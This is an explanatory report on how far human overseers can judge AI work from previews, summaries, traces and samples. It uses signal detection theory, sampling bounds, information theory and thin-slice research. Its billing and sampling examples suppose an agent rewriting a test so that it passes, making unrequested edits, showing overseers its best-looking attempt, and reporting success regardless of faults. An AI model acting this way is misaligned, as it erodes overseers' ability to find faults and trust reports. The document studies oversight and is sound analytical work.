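# What human overseers can judge from previews and summaries of AI work

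## Why overseers see only part of an AI system's work

Human oversight of an AI system means a person, the overseer, checks the system's work and can accept, reject, rate or correct it. The overseer may be a safety researcher at an AI company, a paid rater, or the user who asked for the work. Overseers often judge from a preview instead of reading all the work. A preview is any reduced view of the work, such as a sample page, a plan, a summary or a log of steps. How much to trust this judgment depends on what the preview leaves out and what the overseer is trying to find out.

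A programmer might ask a coding agent (an AI system that carries out many steps on its own) to move a shop's billing software to a new payment provider. An hour later, the agent has changed forty files. In a five-sentence report, it states that the old provider's code is gone, the new provider's code is in place, refunds work as before, all tests pass, and someone still needs to enter a password. The programmer now knows what the agent presents as finished, and can confirm some of it in a minute by running the tests again. But a careless agent could have written the same report as a careful one, so the programmer cannot tell from it whether refunds work in cases that no test covers, whether the agent rewrote a test to make it pass, or whether any of the forty files contains an edit that nobody requested.

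### Scalable oversight and training on human ratings

The programmer's difficulty is a small example of what AI researchers call scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Supervision can take the form of labels (this answer is correct), reward signals (this answer earns a high score) or critiques (this step does not follow). An older definition, from Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016, focuses on how to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight when training an AI system.

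Overseers face two obstacles, the difficulty of the work and its volume. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that volume is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand. The billing case fits this argument because the programmer could understand any one of the forty files but doesn't have time to read them all. Where the work is also difficult, overseers face what Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, call a dependency trap. People most want help from AI where expert human judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need that same judgment to know whether the help is any good.

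Human judgments also shape the systems themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people score a model's answers or pick the better of two. A second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce answers with a high predicted rating. If the raters saw only five-sentence reports, the training rewards good five-sentence reports, whether or not the forty files match them. An error that many raters share does more damage here than one programmer's oversight, because the model learns from it.

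### How much AI systems produce and how much people read

The best figures on how much work AI systems do come from the companies that build them. In May 2026 Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude's share had passed 90% by November. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. At OpenAI, agents in the research organisation put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026); by November the figure was 5.7.

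Other firms show the same pattern. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites Google's statement that AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve, and reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce over 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code in them. (A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a codebase.)

People can read work faster than they can write it, but not fast enough to check everything an AI system can produce. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If checking a fix takes a tenth as long as writing it, checking them all would still take that engineer nearly five months. Such large jobs are unusual but becoming more common. The research institute Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long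 each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, on 8% of the days core contributors worked in the second quarter of 2026, their changes would have taken more than 24 hours in total, up from 2% a year earlier. The estimates are rough, and Epoch treats them as an upper bound on the time saved.

Bodkin and colleagues found that the median regular contributor to open-source AI projects submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. The share of pull requests without detectable AI use that received a formal human review stayed near 80%. But human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate for those pull requests and to 36% for ones with detectable AI use. It seems that reviewers still opened the work but commented on much less of it. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention,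 since cleaner code would also draw fewer of them.

The evidence on pull requests written by AI agents is more mixed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them on the code-hosting site GitHub and found no recorded review for 61%. AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest, and people alone reviewed 10%. Someone may have looked at a pull request without leaving a record, and the share without a recorded review also depends on which projects are counted. In repositories where the sample also included human-written pull requests, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's.

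In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human-written ones. But projects still merged the agents' work several times faster and discussed it less per line. For 40.1% of the agents' work, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent; the comparable figure for human work was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues show that whether the rate of independent review is above or below the rate for human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code, so it may take people longer to review.

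People read the smallest share of AI work in the safety monitoring of agents inside AI companies. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. This figure doesn't include code review, so an engineer may well have read the code from an unflagged session. AI systems also filter and summarise the flagged material before people read the 50 transcripts.

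Overseers still take an active part. OpenAI found that over half of the successful agent tasks equivalent to four to eight hours of human work involved at least one human intervention. Someone had to notice, from what was on the screen, that the agent needed correcting.

### Five kinds of preview

Previews differ in what they remove, and the billing case can supply an example of each kind.

| Preview | What the overseer receives | What is missing | In the billing case |
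|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpt | An unaltered part of the work | Coverage: everything outside the part | One of the forty files, read in full |
| Glance | The whole work, very briefly | Viewing time | A ten-second scroll through all the changes |
| Early version | A sketch, pitch, plan or proposal from before the work | Results | The plan the agent posted before it began |
| Summary | A shorter text about the work | Detail | The five-sentence report |
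| Trace | A record of steps, actions and reasoning | All but the steps shown | The log of commands the agent ran |

With an excerpt or a glance, the overseer sees some of the actual work and can at least trust that the lines on the screen are in the file. With a summary, the overseer depends on what its writer, human or machine, chose to mention. An early version, such as a plan, can be accurate in every word and still mislead, because the agent may depart from a good plan or carry it out badly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers nevertheless treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

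A trace can show that the agent ran the tests without showing what the tests check, even though it is often the longest of these views and looks like the fullest. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention. In practice, many overseers therefore only skim the trace. Overseers also commonly combine several views. The programmer in the billing case could read the plan, skim the log, open two files and read the final report, and would still have seen perhaps a twentieth of the code.

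### What it means for a judgment to be reliable

People use "reliable" for at least three properties of a judgment, and a study that measures one may reveal little about the others.

A judgment is accurate when it matches a criterion, the outcome that counts as the right answer. For a code change, the criterion might be whether the code works, whether it survives a year without repair, or whether senior engineers approve of it. A change can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026. A second instance of Claude judged the sessions and counted those in which the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. This criterion could miss a silent defect, meaning a fault that triggers no visible warning, because the user may see nothing to correct in wrong code that passes every test. An overseer's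 accuracy also has to be compared with the accuracy of accepting everything unread. If 95 of 100 changes are sound, an overseer who does that is right 95% of the time and catches no faults.

Agreement is how closely different judges match one another. It is easy to measure because it requires no right answer, so people often use it in place of accuracy. Suppose ten agents have each made a change, and only five of the changes work. Three overseers read only the closing reports. Five reports are clear and confident, but four of those describe changes that fail. All three overseers accept the five clear reports and reject the rest. They agree on every item but are wrong on eight of the ten, whereas coin flips would be wrong on about five. They all relied on the same misleading cue, so adding a fourth overseer with the same habits would not help.

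Disagreement between overseers tells us more about their accuracy than agreement does. If two overseers differ on 40 of 100 accept-or-reject decisions, one of them must be wrong each time, so together they make at least 40 errors and their average accuracy cannot exceed 80%. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy. In some research on first impressions, accuracy is measured against other people's ratings, so an accurate judge is only someone who predicts those ratings well.

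An overseer is calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy. A calibrated overseer who feels 70% sure about each of a hundred changes is right about seventy of them. That accuracy is mediocre, but the overseer knows which cases are doubtful and can escalate them, which means moving from the preview to a full examination. An overseer who feels sure of everything has no reason to escalate anything. More information does not always improve calibration. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants grew more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

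### What the overseer is trying to find out

Some properties of a piece of work show nearly everywhere in it, so almost any excerpt will reveal them. A reader can usually tell from one page of a long document whether the prose is fluent and the tone polite, and from one file whether a programmer names things clumsily. A local fault sits in one place. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, triggered by a single obscure debugging flag. The crashes at least showed that something was wrong, but other local faults may give no such sign. If one of forty billing files rounds refunds in the wrong direction, an overseer who opens a single file at random has one chance in forty of picking the file with the error, and may still fail to notice it.

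Correctness is hard to judge from previews, largely because one wrong line can make the whole change wrong, however good the other lines are. Overseers are still tempted to infer correctness from qualities they can see. In some of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues review, users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. This inference has some basis when careless writing and careless reasoning tend to come from the same person. It is much weaker for a language model, which can write fluently about almost anything.

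How far an overseer can rely on summaries also depends on the decision. An overseer may want to rank many items, say to choose which to read first, or to certify one item as safe to use. Suppose 200 changes arrive in a week and ten are faulty. The overseer has time to read 20 in full, picks the 20 that look most suspicious from their summaries, and finds four of the faulty ones. A random 20 would have contained one on average, so the summaries helped the overseer choose what to read. Six faulty changes remain among the 180 unread ones, a rate of one in thirty, compared with one in twenty among the original 200. That rate may be acceptable for a change to the colour of a button, but a programmer about to switch on a new billing system would probably want a lower one.

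## The arithmetic of judging from a partial view

The overseer with 200 code changes flagged the 20 that looked most suspicious and caught four of the ten faulty ones. That is 40% of the faulty changes, but the overseer also flagged 16 of the 190 sound ones, or 8%. We need both percentages to judge the result, because someone who flagged every change would catch every fault without telling good work from bad.

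Signal detection theory combines the two. Psychologists first applied it to perception, such as how well people detect a tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in lie detection, jury decisions, medical diagnosis and factory inspection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

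### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A preview leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty work arouses more suspicion on average than sound work, but some sound work looks odd and some faulty work looks fine. The overseer flags an item when suspicion passes a threshold. Flagging a faulty item is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty items flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged.

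A lower threshold raises both rates and a higher one lowers both. To catch more faults without more false alarms, the overseer needs a better view or more skill, so that faulty and sound work overlap less. The measure of this is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). It is the distance between the average suspicion that faulty work arouses and the average for sound work, in units of the spread (the standard deviation) within each group. The two rates are enough to calculate it:

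d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. For the 200 changes, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.084) is −1.38, so d′ is about 1.1. A d′ of 0 means the overseer cannot tell faulty work from sound work.

Researchers often report the area under the curve instead. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area below it usually lies between 0.5 (chance) and 1 (perfect). It also has a simpler meaning: it is the probability that an overseer who sees one faulty and one sound item side by side picks out the faulty one. The conversion is

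area = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The √2 is there because a comparison of two items involves the spread of both. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an area of 0.76, and a d′ of 2.5 to 0.96.

The remedy for errors of judgment can depend on whether they come from sensitivity or from the threshold. In 1949 the head of a radiology society reported that radiologists sometimes disagreed about the same X-ray. Researchers later found that this was partly because radiologists used different thresholds. Radiologists then learned to go through all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. Stanislaw and Todorov also note that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has changed and not because they have become worse at telling good items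 from bad.

The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for faulty and sound work. Equal spread is doubtful in many tasks, probably including AI oversight, where some faults are glaring and others are invisible in the preview. If the spreads differ, an overseer's d′ will change with their threshold.

Tests of overseers have to count false alarms as well as hits. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns that scoring only hits rewards suspicion. It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. Such tests usually contain few errors, so perfect scores are common, and z of a perfect score is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one error to the counts, so someone who catches all five errors gets a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 92%.

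### When 2% of outputs are faulty

Suppose two overseers judge the same 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are faulty, a base rate of 2%. One has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2.5. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) gives roughly these values for radiologists viewing chest X-rays at a glance and freely. Both overseers use a neutral threshold, halfway between the average suspicion raised by sound outputs and the average raised by faulty ones, where a sound output and a faulty one are equally likely to produce that level of suspicion. For a d′ of 1, this threshold lies half a standard deviation from each average, so the hit rate is Φ(0.5), or 69%, and the false alarm rate is 31%.

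| | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged, of 200 | 138 (69%) | 179 (89%) |
| Sound outputs flagged, of 9,800 | 3,024 (31%) | 1,035 (11%) |
| Share of flagged outputs that are faulty | 4% | 15% |
| Share of passed outputs that are faulty | 0.9% | 0.24% |

Even at a d′ of 2.5, where an overseer catches 89% of faults, about six out of seven flagged outputs are sound. Sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so false alarms on a small share of them outnumber the correct flags. The flags still save work. An overseer who fully examines every flagged output finds one fault per 23 examinations at a d′ of 1 and one per seven at 2.5, compared with one per 50 when choosing at random.

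At a d′ of 1, a pass gives modest reassurance. By judging every output and raising more than 3,000 alarms, the overseer has cut the fault rate among the passed outputs from 2% to 0.9%.

This overseer is also right on only 69% of outputs, while someone who accepts everything unread is right on 98%. An overseer with a d′ of 1 who wanted only to be right as often as possible should flag an output only when their level of suspicion is at least 49 times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one. At that threshold, the overseer flags almost nothing and catches about one fault in 2,900. An overseer with a d′ of 2.5 and the same aim would catch 38% of the faults and raise about 25 false alarms. The neutral threshold is the right choice when a missed fault is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

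People do not set their thresholds by this arithmetic, and they tend to raise them when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large rise in the threshold when targets were rare (1.8 on a standardised scale, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large) and no reliable change in d′. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, so the average may be too high. The shift was larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right, perhaps because they were repeatedly told that there was nothing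 to find.

These were visual searches, and reviewing code or reports may differ. But if the threshold of an overseer with a d′ of 1 drifted one standard deviation above neutral after months of mostly sound work, the hit rate would fall from 69% to 31%. About 1.5% of the passed outputs would be faulty, not much better than the 2% before review.

### Reading pages at random

If an AI system writes a 300-page report with one bad page, an overseer who reads ten pages at random has a 10 in 300 chance, or about 3%, of reading the bad one.

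An overseer is much more likely to come across a fault if it is diffuse. If a share p of the pages is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen pages are all sound is about (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tenth of the pages are bad and the overseer reads ten, that chance is about 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so the overseer sees at least one bad page about 65% of the time. For a 300-page report, the exact figure is 66%, because the overseer never draws the same page twice. The table gives exact figures for a report of that length.

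| Bad pages out of 300 | Chance of meeting one in 10 random pages | Chance in 30 random pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% |
| 15 | 41% | 80% |
| 30 | 66% | 96% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad page, the overseer would need to read 28 pages if 30 were bad, and 285 if only one were. Reading a bit more is therefore a good way to catch faults spread across many pages, but not those confined to a few.

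These figures hold only if the overseer recognises every bad page they read. If they recognise a bad page only half the time, the chance of catching the single bad page falls below 2%, and the chance of catching the diffuse fault falls from 65% to about 40%.

### What a clean sample shows

If ten random pages turn out to be sound, how many bad pages could the rest still contain? A quick answer comes from the rule of three: when n random checks find no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 3/n. To derive it, look for the fault rate p at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

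(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n outputs contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A clean sample of 300 outputs gives an upper bound of 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000. The approximation works best above about 30 checks. For ten pages it gives 30%, whereas the exact bound is 26%, so a quarter of a report could be bad even if ten randomly chosen pages are clean.

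Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. They examined published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, and found that the upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. They thought it premature or even irresponsible to call an operation the method of choice based on one such series.

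Finding a fault can be much stronger evidence than finding none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows this for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Its example is a 520-trial test of whether a system fails at its old rate or half as often. If the old rate is one in 10,000, a clean result raises the odds that the system has improved by less than 3%, while a single failure cuts those odds almost in half. If the old rate is one in 100, exactly one failure is evidence of improvement, because a system that had not improved would fail about five times on average.

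According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a textbook on business statistics, the rule of three requires the checks to be independent and the probability of a fault to be the same in each. Random selection from the whole work meets these conditions well enough, but many excerpts are not random. An overseer who reads the first 30 pages of a report learns about the introduction, where errors may be rarer than in the appendices. Thirty files from one folder may all depend on the same piece of code, in which case checking them all is closer to one check than to 30.

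A clean excerpt is weaker evidence when someone chose it because it looks good, as when an agent makes several attempts and shows the overseer the best-looking one, or a developer picks the pages for a demonstration. The excerpt is likely to be clean even if the rest has many faults, so (1 − p)ⁿ no longer describes the chance of seeing a clean one, and the bound of 3/n has no basis. Reading more pages from the same selection doesn't help. Ten pages the overseer picks with a random number generator are better evidence about the fault rate than a hundred the agent picks.

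### Why a summary holds less than the work but can still help

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what any summary can reveal. Let F stand for whether the work has a certain fault, W for the work itself and S for a summary that someone wrote from the work alone. Then

I(F; S) ≤ I(F; W)

where I(F; S), the mutual information between F and S, is the average amount by which reading S reduces uncertainty about F. In words, a summary cannot carry more information about a fault than the work itself does. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, presents the inequality as an example of a theorem that sounds obvious once someone puts it into plain English.

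If half of all billing jobs like the one in the earlier example contain a certain refund error, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given job contains it. An expert who studies all forty files gains the whole bit. If the agent always reports that refunds work as before, whether or not the error is present, its report carries zero bits about the error. If the agent mentions the error in half of the jobs that have it, and never mentions it falsely, its report carries about 0.31 bits.

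The overseer cannot recover the lost information by reading the report more carefully or by asking a second AI system to analyse it, because each further summary can only keep or lose information.

The inequality applies only if the writer of the summary had no source of information about the fault other than the files. An agent that saw a warning while running the software could mention it in the report, even though none of the forty files records it. The report still could not contain more information about the fault than the files and the agent's whole session combined.

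A reader can be better off with a summary even though the work always holds at least as much information, because mutual information doesn't account for the time and skill needed to extract it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. In principle, an encrypted message holds the same information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it, but a human reader can use only the plain text.

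Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a set V of prediction methods that a particular reader is able to apply:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the smallest average error (on a logarithmic scale) the reader can achieve when predicting Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the smallest error after seeing X. The difference between them is the usable information X gives the reader about Y. If the reader has no limits, this difference equals ordinary mutual information. For a limited reader, processing X can increase the usable information, as decryption does, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

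Suppose an overseer has time to read only ten pages of a 300-page report that contains one bad page. Ten pages chosen at random will include the bad one about 3% of the time. A one-page summary that points to the bad page in 40% of cases would be about twelve times as useful to this overseer, and would leave time to read that page. In the other 60% of cases, the summary doesn't mention the fault, and the overseer is left with something close to random reading. For someone who can read all 300 pages, the same summary adds only convenience.

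### Averaging several overseers

An organisation can also show the same preview to several overseers and average their ratings. Each rating combines what the overseers respond to in common with influences peculiar to one person, such as a bad mood or a misread line. Averaging tends to cancel the individual influences. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the size of the gain:

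r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here r is the correlation between the ratings of two single overseers (0 if unrelated, 1 if they match perfectly), and k is the number of overseers. The result, r_k, is the expected correlation between the average rating of k overseers and the average rating of another k like them. If two overseers' ratings correlate at 0.3, the average ratings of two panels of five correlate at 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. The correlation reaches 0.81 for panels of ten and 0.90 for panels of twenty, so the first few extra overseers add the most.

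But the formula gives only the agreement between panels, and overseers can agree because they make the same errors. If each overseer's ratings correlate at 0.3 with the real quality of the work, the accuracy of a panel's average is 0.3 × √(r_k/r), or 0.45 for the panel of five. A shared habit, such as trusting a confident tone, could raise r from 0.3 to 0.6 while leaving each overseer's accuracy unchanged. Agreement between panels of five would then rise from 0.68 to 0.88, but accuracy would fall from 0.45 to 0.36. Adding more overseers with this habit could not raise accuracy above 0.39, because averaging cannot cancel an error that they all make.

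Correlated errors limit d′ in the same way. If six overseers each have a d′ of 1 and their errors are independent, their average suspicion has a d′ of √6, or about 2.4, close to that of the overseer with the fuller view in the 2% example. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the average has a d′ of only 1.3, and adding more overseers can't raise it above about 1.4.

Majority votes can do worse than single judges. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*). When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and majority votes of seven students missed more. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 −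 p), which is less than p whenever p is below one half. At less extreme base rates, where individuals were right more often than not, voting reduced errors.

Shared errors are easier to correct when the organisation has some items with known answers. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Pooling nine yes-or-no judgments per image missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other users gave probabilities, and the researchers used images with known answers to adjust first each person's probabilities and then the group averages. The adjusted averages missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and gave false alarms on about 3% of the healthy ones. The users had tended to underestimate the chance of cancer, and the researchers could use the known answers to measure by how much.

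## Accuracy from short excerpts of behavior

Psychologists have long studied what people can tell from a short, unaltered piece of someone's behavior. In a typical experiment, strangers watch a few seconds of video of a teacher or therapist and rate the person on traits such as warmth and competence. Researchers then compare those ratings with a separate measure, such as a supervisor's evaluation. The clip is an excerpt, like one billing file out of forty, but judging a person's manner is very different from judging whether a program is correct.

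### The 1992 meta-analysis

Ambady and Rosenthal (1992), in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, called such excerpts "thin slices" and combined the existing research on them. They accepted studies in which judges saw or heard at most five minutes of each person. Each study had to compare the judgments with either an objective fact, such as whether the person was lying, or a rating by someone well placed to know, such as a therapist's supervisor. Forty-four studies qualified, but some used the same subjects, which left 38 independent results.

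The average correlation between the judges' ratings and the criterion was 0.39. All 38 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.10 to 0.87, but the median was 0.30, so a few very strong results raised the average.

Ambady and Rosenthal translate the correlation of 0.39 into correct classifications nearly 70% of the time with the clips, compared with about 30% without them. The 30% figure is misleading, because someone guessing without a clip would be right half the time. Both figures come from a formula that converts a correlation r into two rates, 0.5 + r/2 and 0.5 − r/2. Suppose 100 of 200 teachers are good, and judges sort the 200 into 100 who look good and 100 who look poor. If r is 0.39, about 70 of the teachers who look good are good, and so are about 30 of those who look poor.

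This conversion assumes that the judgment and the criterion are both yes-or-no and that both split evenly. If both instead vary along bell curves, then at a correlation of 0.39 judges would place only about 63% of people on the correct side of the average. If only 2% of the teachers were poor, most of those who looked poor would be good, just as most flagged outputs are sound when faults are rare.

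The 0.39 also describes groups of judges. The studies typically averaged many people's ratings (the median study had 37 judges) before comparing them with the criterion, so a lone overseer would probably do worse.

Thin slices became famous because Ambady and Rosenthal found no significant trend in accuracy as excerpts got longer. Excerpts under 30 seconds gave an average correlation of 0.33 and those of four to five minutes gave 0.45, but the correlations for lengths in between went up and down. The short clips also compared well with much longer assessments. In the 1940s, assessors used psychological tests, interviews and practical exercises to predict how well officers of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, would do their jobs. Their predictions correlated at 0.26 with later appraisals.

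### Silent clips of teachers

*Half a Minute* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1993) is the best-known demonstration. The researchers used videotapes of 13 graduate students teaching undergraduate classes. From each hour-long tape they took three ten-second clips, one each from the beginning, middle and end, and removed the sound. Nine undergraduates who didn't know the teachers rated every clip on 15 traits, on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers compared these ratings with the average rating that each teacher's own students gave at the end of the semester.

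A second study repeated the procedure with 13 high school teachers and eight judges, but used the principal's rating of each teacher as the criterion. The table shows how strongly the averaged trait ratings correlated with each criterion.

| Trait, as judged from silent clips | College teachers (rated by students) | High school teachers (rated by principal) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.84 | 0.58 |
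| Confident | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Dominant | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Active | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Likable | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Warm | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Competent | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Supportive | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Professional | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Accepting | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Attentive | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Empathic | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Honest | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Not anxious | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Traits combined | 0.76 | 0.68 |

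The teachers' attractiveness explains little of this. Two further judges rated the college teachers' attractiveness from a still image, and controlling for it lowered the combined correlation only from 0.76 to 0.74. Most individual gestures didn't matter much either, although college teachers who fidgeted with their hands got clearly lower ratings from their students (a correlation of −0.70). The judges' overall impressions predicted the criterion better than most counts of smiles, nods and frowns did.

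These correlations come from very few teachers. With 13 teachers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.76 runs from about 0.36 to 0.92. The university's teaching center had also picked the college teachers to have widely differing student ratings, which tends to raise a correlation because it is easier to tell excellent teachers from poor ones than good teachers from fairly good ones. This selection can't fully explain the results, because the principal rated every high school teacher either 4 or 5 out of 5, and judgments based on the clips still predicted which rating each teacher received.

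As in the meta-analysis, the researchers averaged the judges' ratings. Two individual judges' combined ratings of the college teachers correlated with each other at only 0.36, while the nine-judge average had a reliability of 0.85. Based on those figures, one judge's ratings would have correlated with the student ratings at roughly 0.5 instead of 0.76. For the high school teachers, the same calculation gives about 0.44 instead of 0.68.

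In a third study, Ambady and Rosenthal cut the clips to five seconds and then to two, and recruited 32 new judges. For the college teachers, the combined correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.44 with five-second clips, then rose to 0.71 with two-second clips. For the high school teachers, it fell from 0.68 to 0.47 and then to 0.31. Neither set of changes was statistically significant, and they concluded that longer clips had not made judgments significantly more accurate. But with only 13 teachers in each group, even a real drop from 0.68 to 0.31 could easily fail to reach significance.

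### Whether a longer excerpt helps

The 1992 meta-analysis compared studies that used short clips with studies that used longer ones, but the studies also differed in whom the judges watched and what they had to judge. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, a review of research on excerpt length, consider this an imprecise test for that reason. In the meta-analysis, all four results for exposures of two to four minutes came from lie detection, which had the lowest average accuracy of any type of judgment. Only two of the seven results for exposures under 30 seconds came from lie detection. If longer clips help but researchers happened to use them for harder tasks, the comparison could fail to show the benefit.

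A better test varies the length of the excerpt and keeps everything else the same. Carney, Colvin and Hall did this in *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, using videos of 30 college students, each getting to know a stranger in a five-minute conversation. They divided 334 judges into groups. One group saw whole conversations, and the others saw clips of 5, 20, 45 or 60 seconds from the first, third or fifth minute. The researchers compared judgments of personality with the average of ratings by the students themselves, their friends and their parents. They compared judgments of intelligence with scores on a 12-minute test, and judgments of emotion with trained coders' descriptions of the full conversation. They calculated accuracy separately for each judge before averaging, so their figures describe how accurate one person is on average.

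| What judges rated | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Negative emotion | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Intelligence | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Average of all eight qualities | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Longer clips improved accuracy on average, mostly within the first minute, but the gain depended on the trait being judged. Judges of extraversion became far more accurate with time, whereas judges of intelligence did no better after five minutes of small talk than after five seconds. Their accuracy was modest at both lengths, so the lack of improvement doesn't mean that five seconds are enough to judge intelligence well. Only 24 judges saw the full five minutes, so the five-minute results are the least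 certain.

Studies of much longer observation also find small gains in accuracy, or none. Murphy and Hall describe one experiment in which people judged personality significantly more accurately after 25 to 30 minutes of video than after 5 to 10. According to Carney and colleagues, accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26. In another experiment, people who had spent three hours with someone judged the person's personality no more accurately than people who had spent 50 minutes.

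Researchers have also studied how well part of a recording represents the rest. Murphy, Hall, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability and validity of nonverbal thin slices in social interactions*, counted or timed six behaviors in segments of 30 seconds or a minute from conversations, job interviews and medical students' practice consultations. People who looked at their partner a lot in one segment generally did so in the others. Nodding was also consistent, though less so, and speaking time varied much more between segments. By the Spearman-Brown formula, three segments would give a dependable measure of gaze (a reliability of 0.80), but speaking time would need twelve, more than some of the conversations contained.

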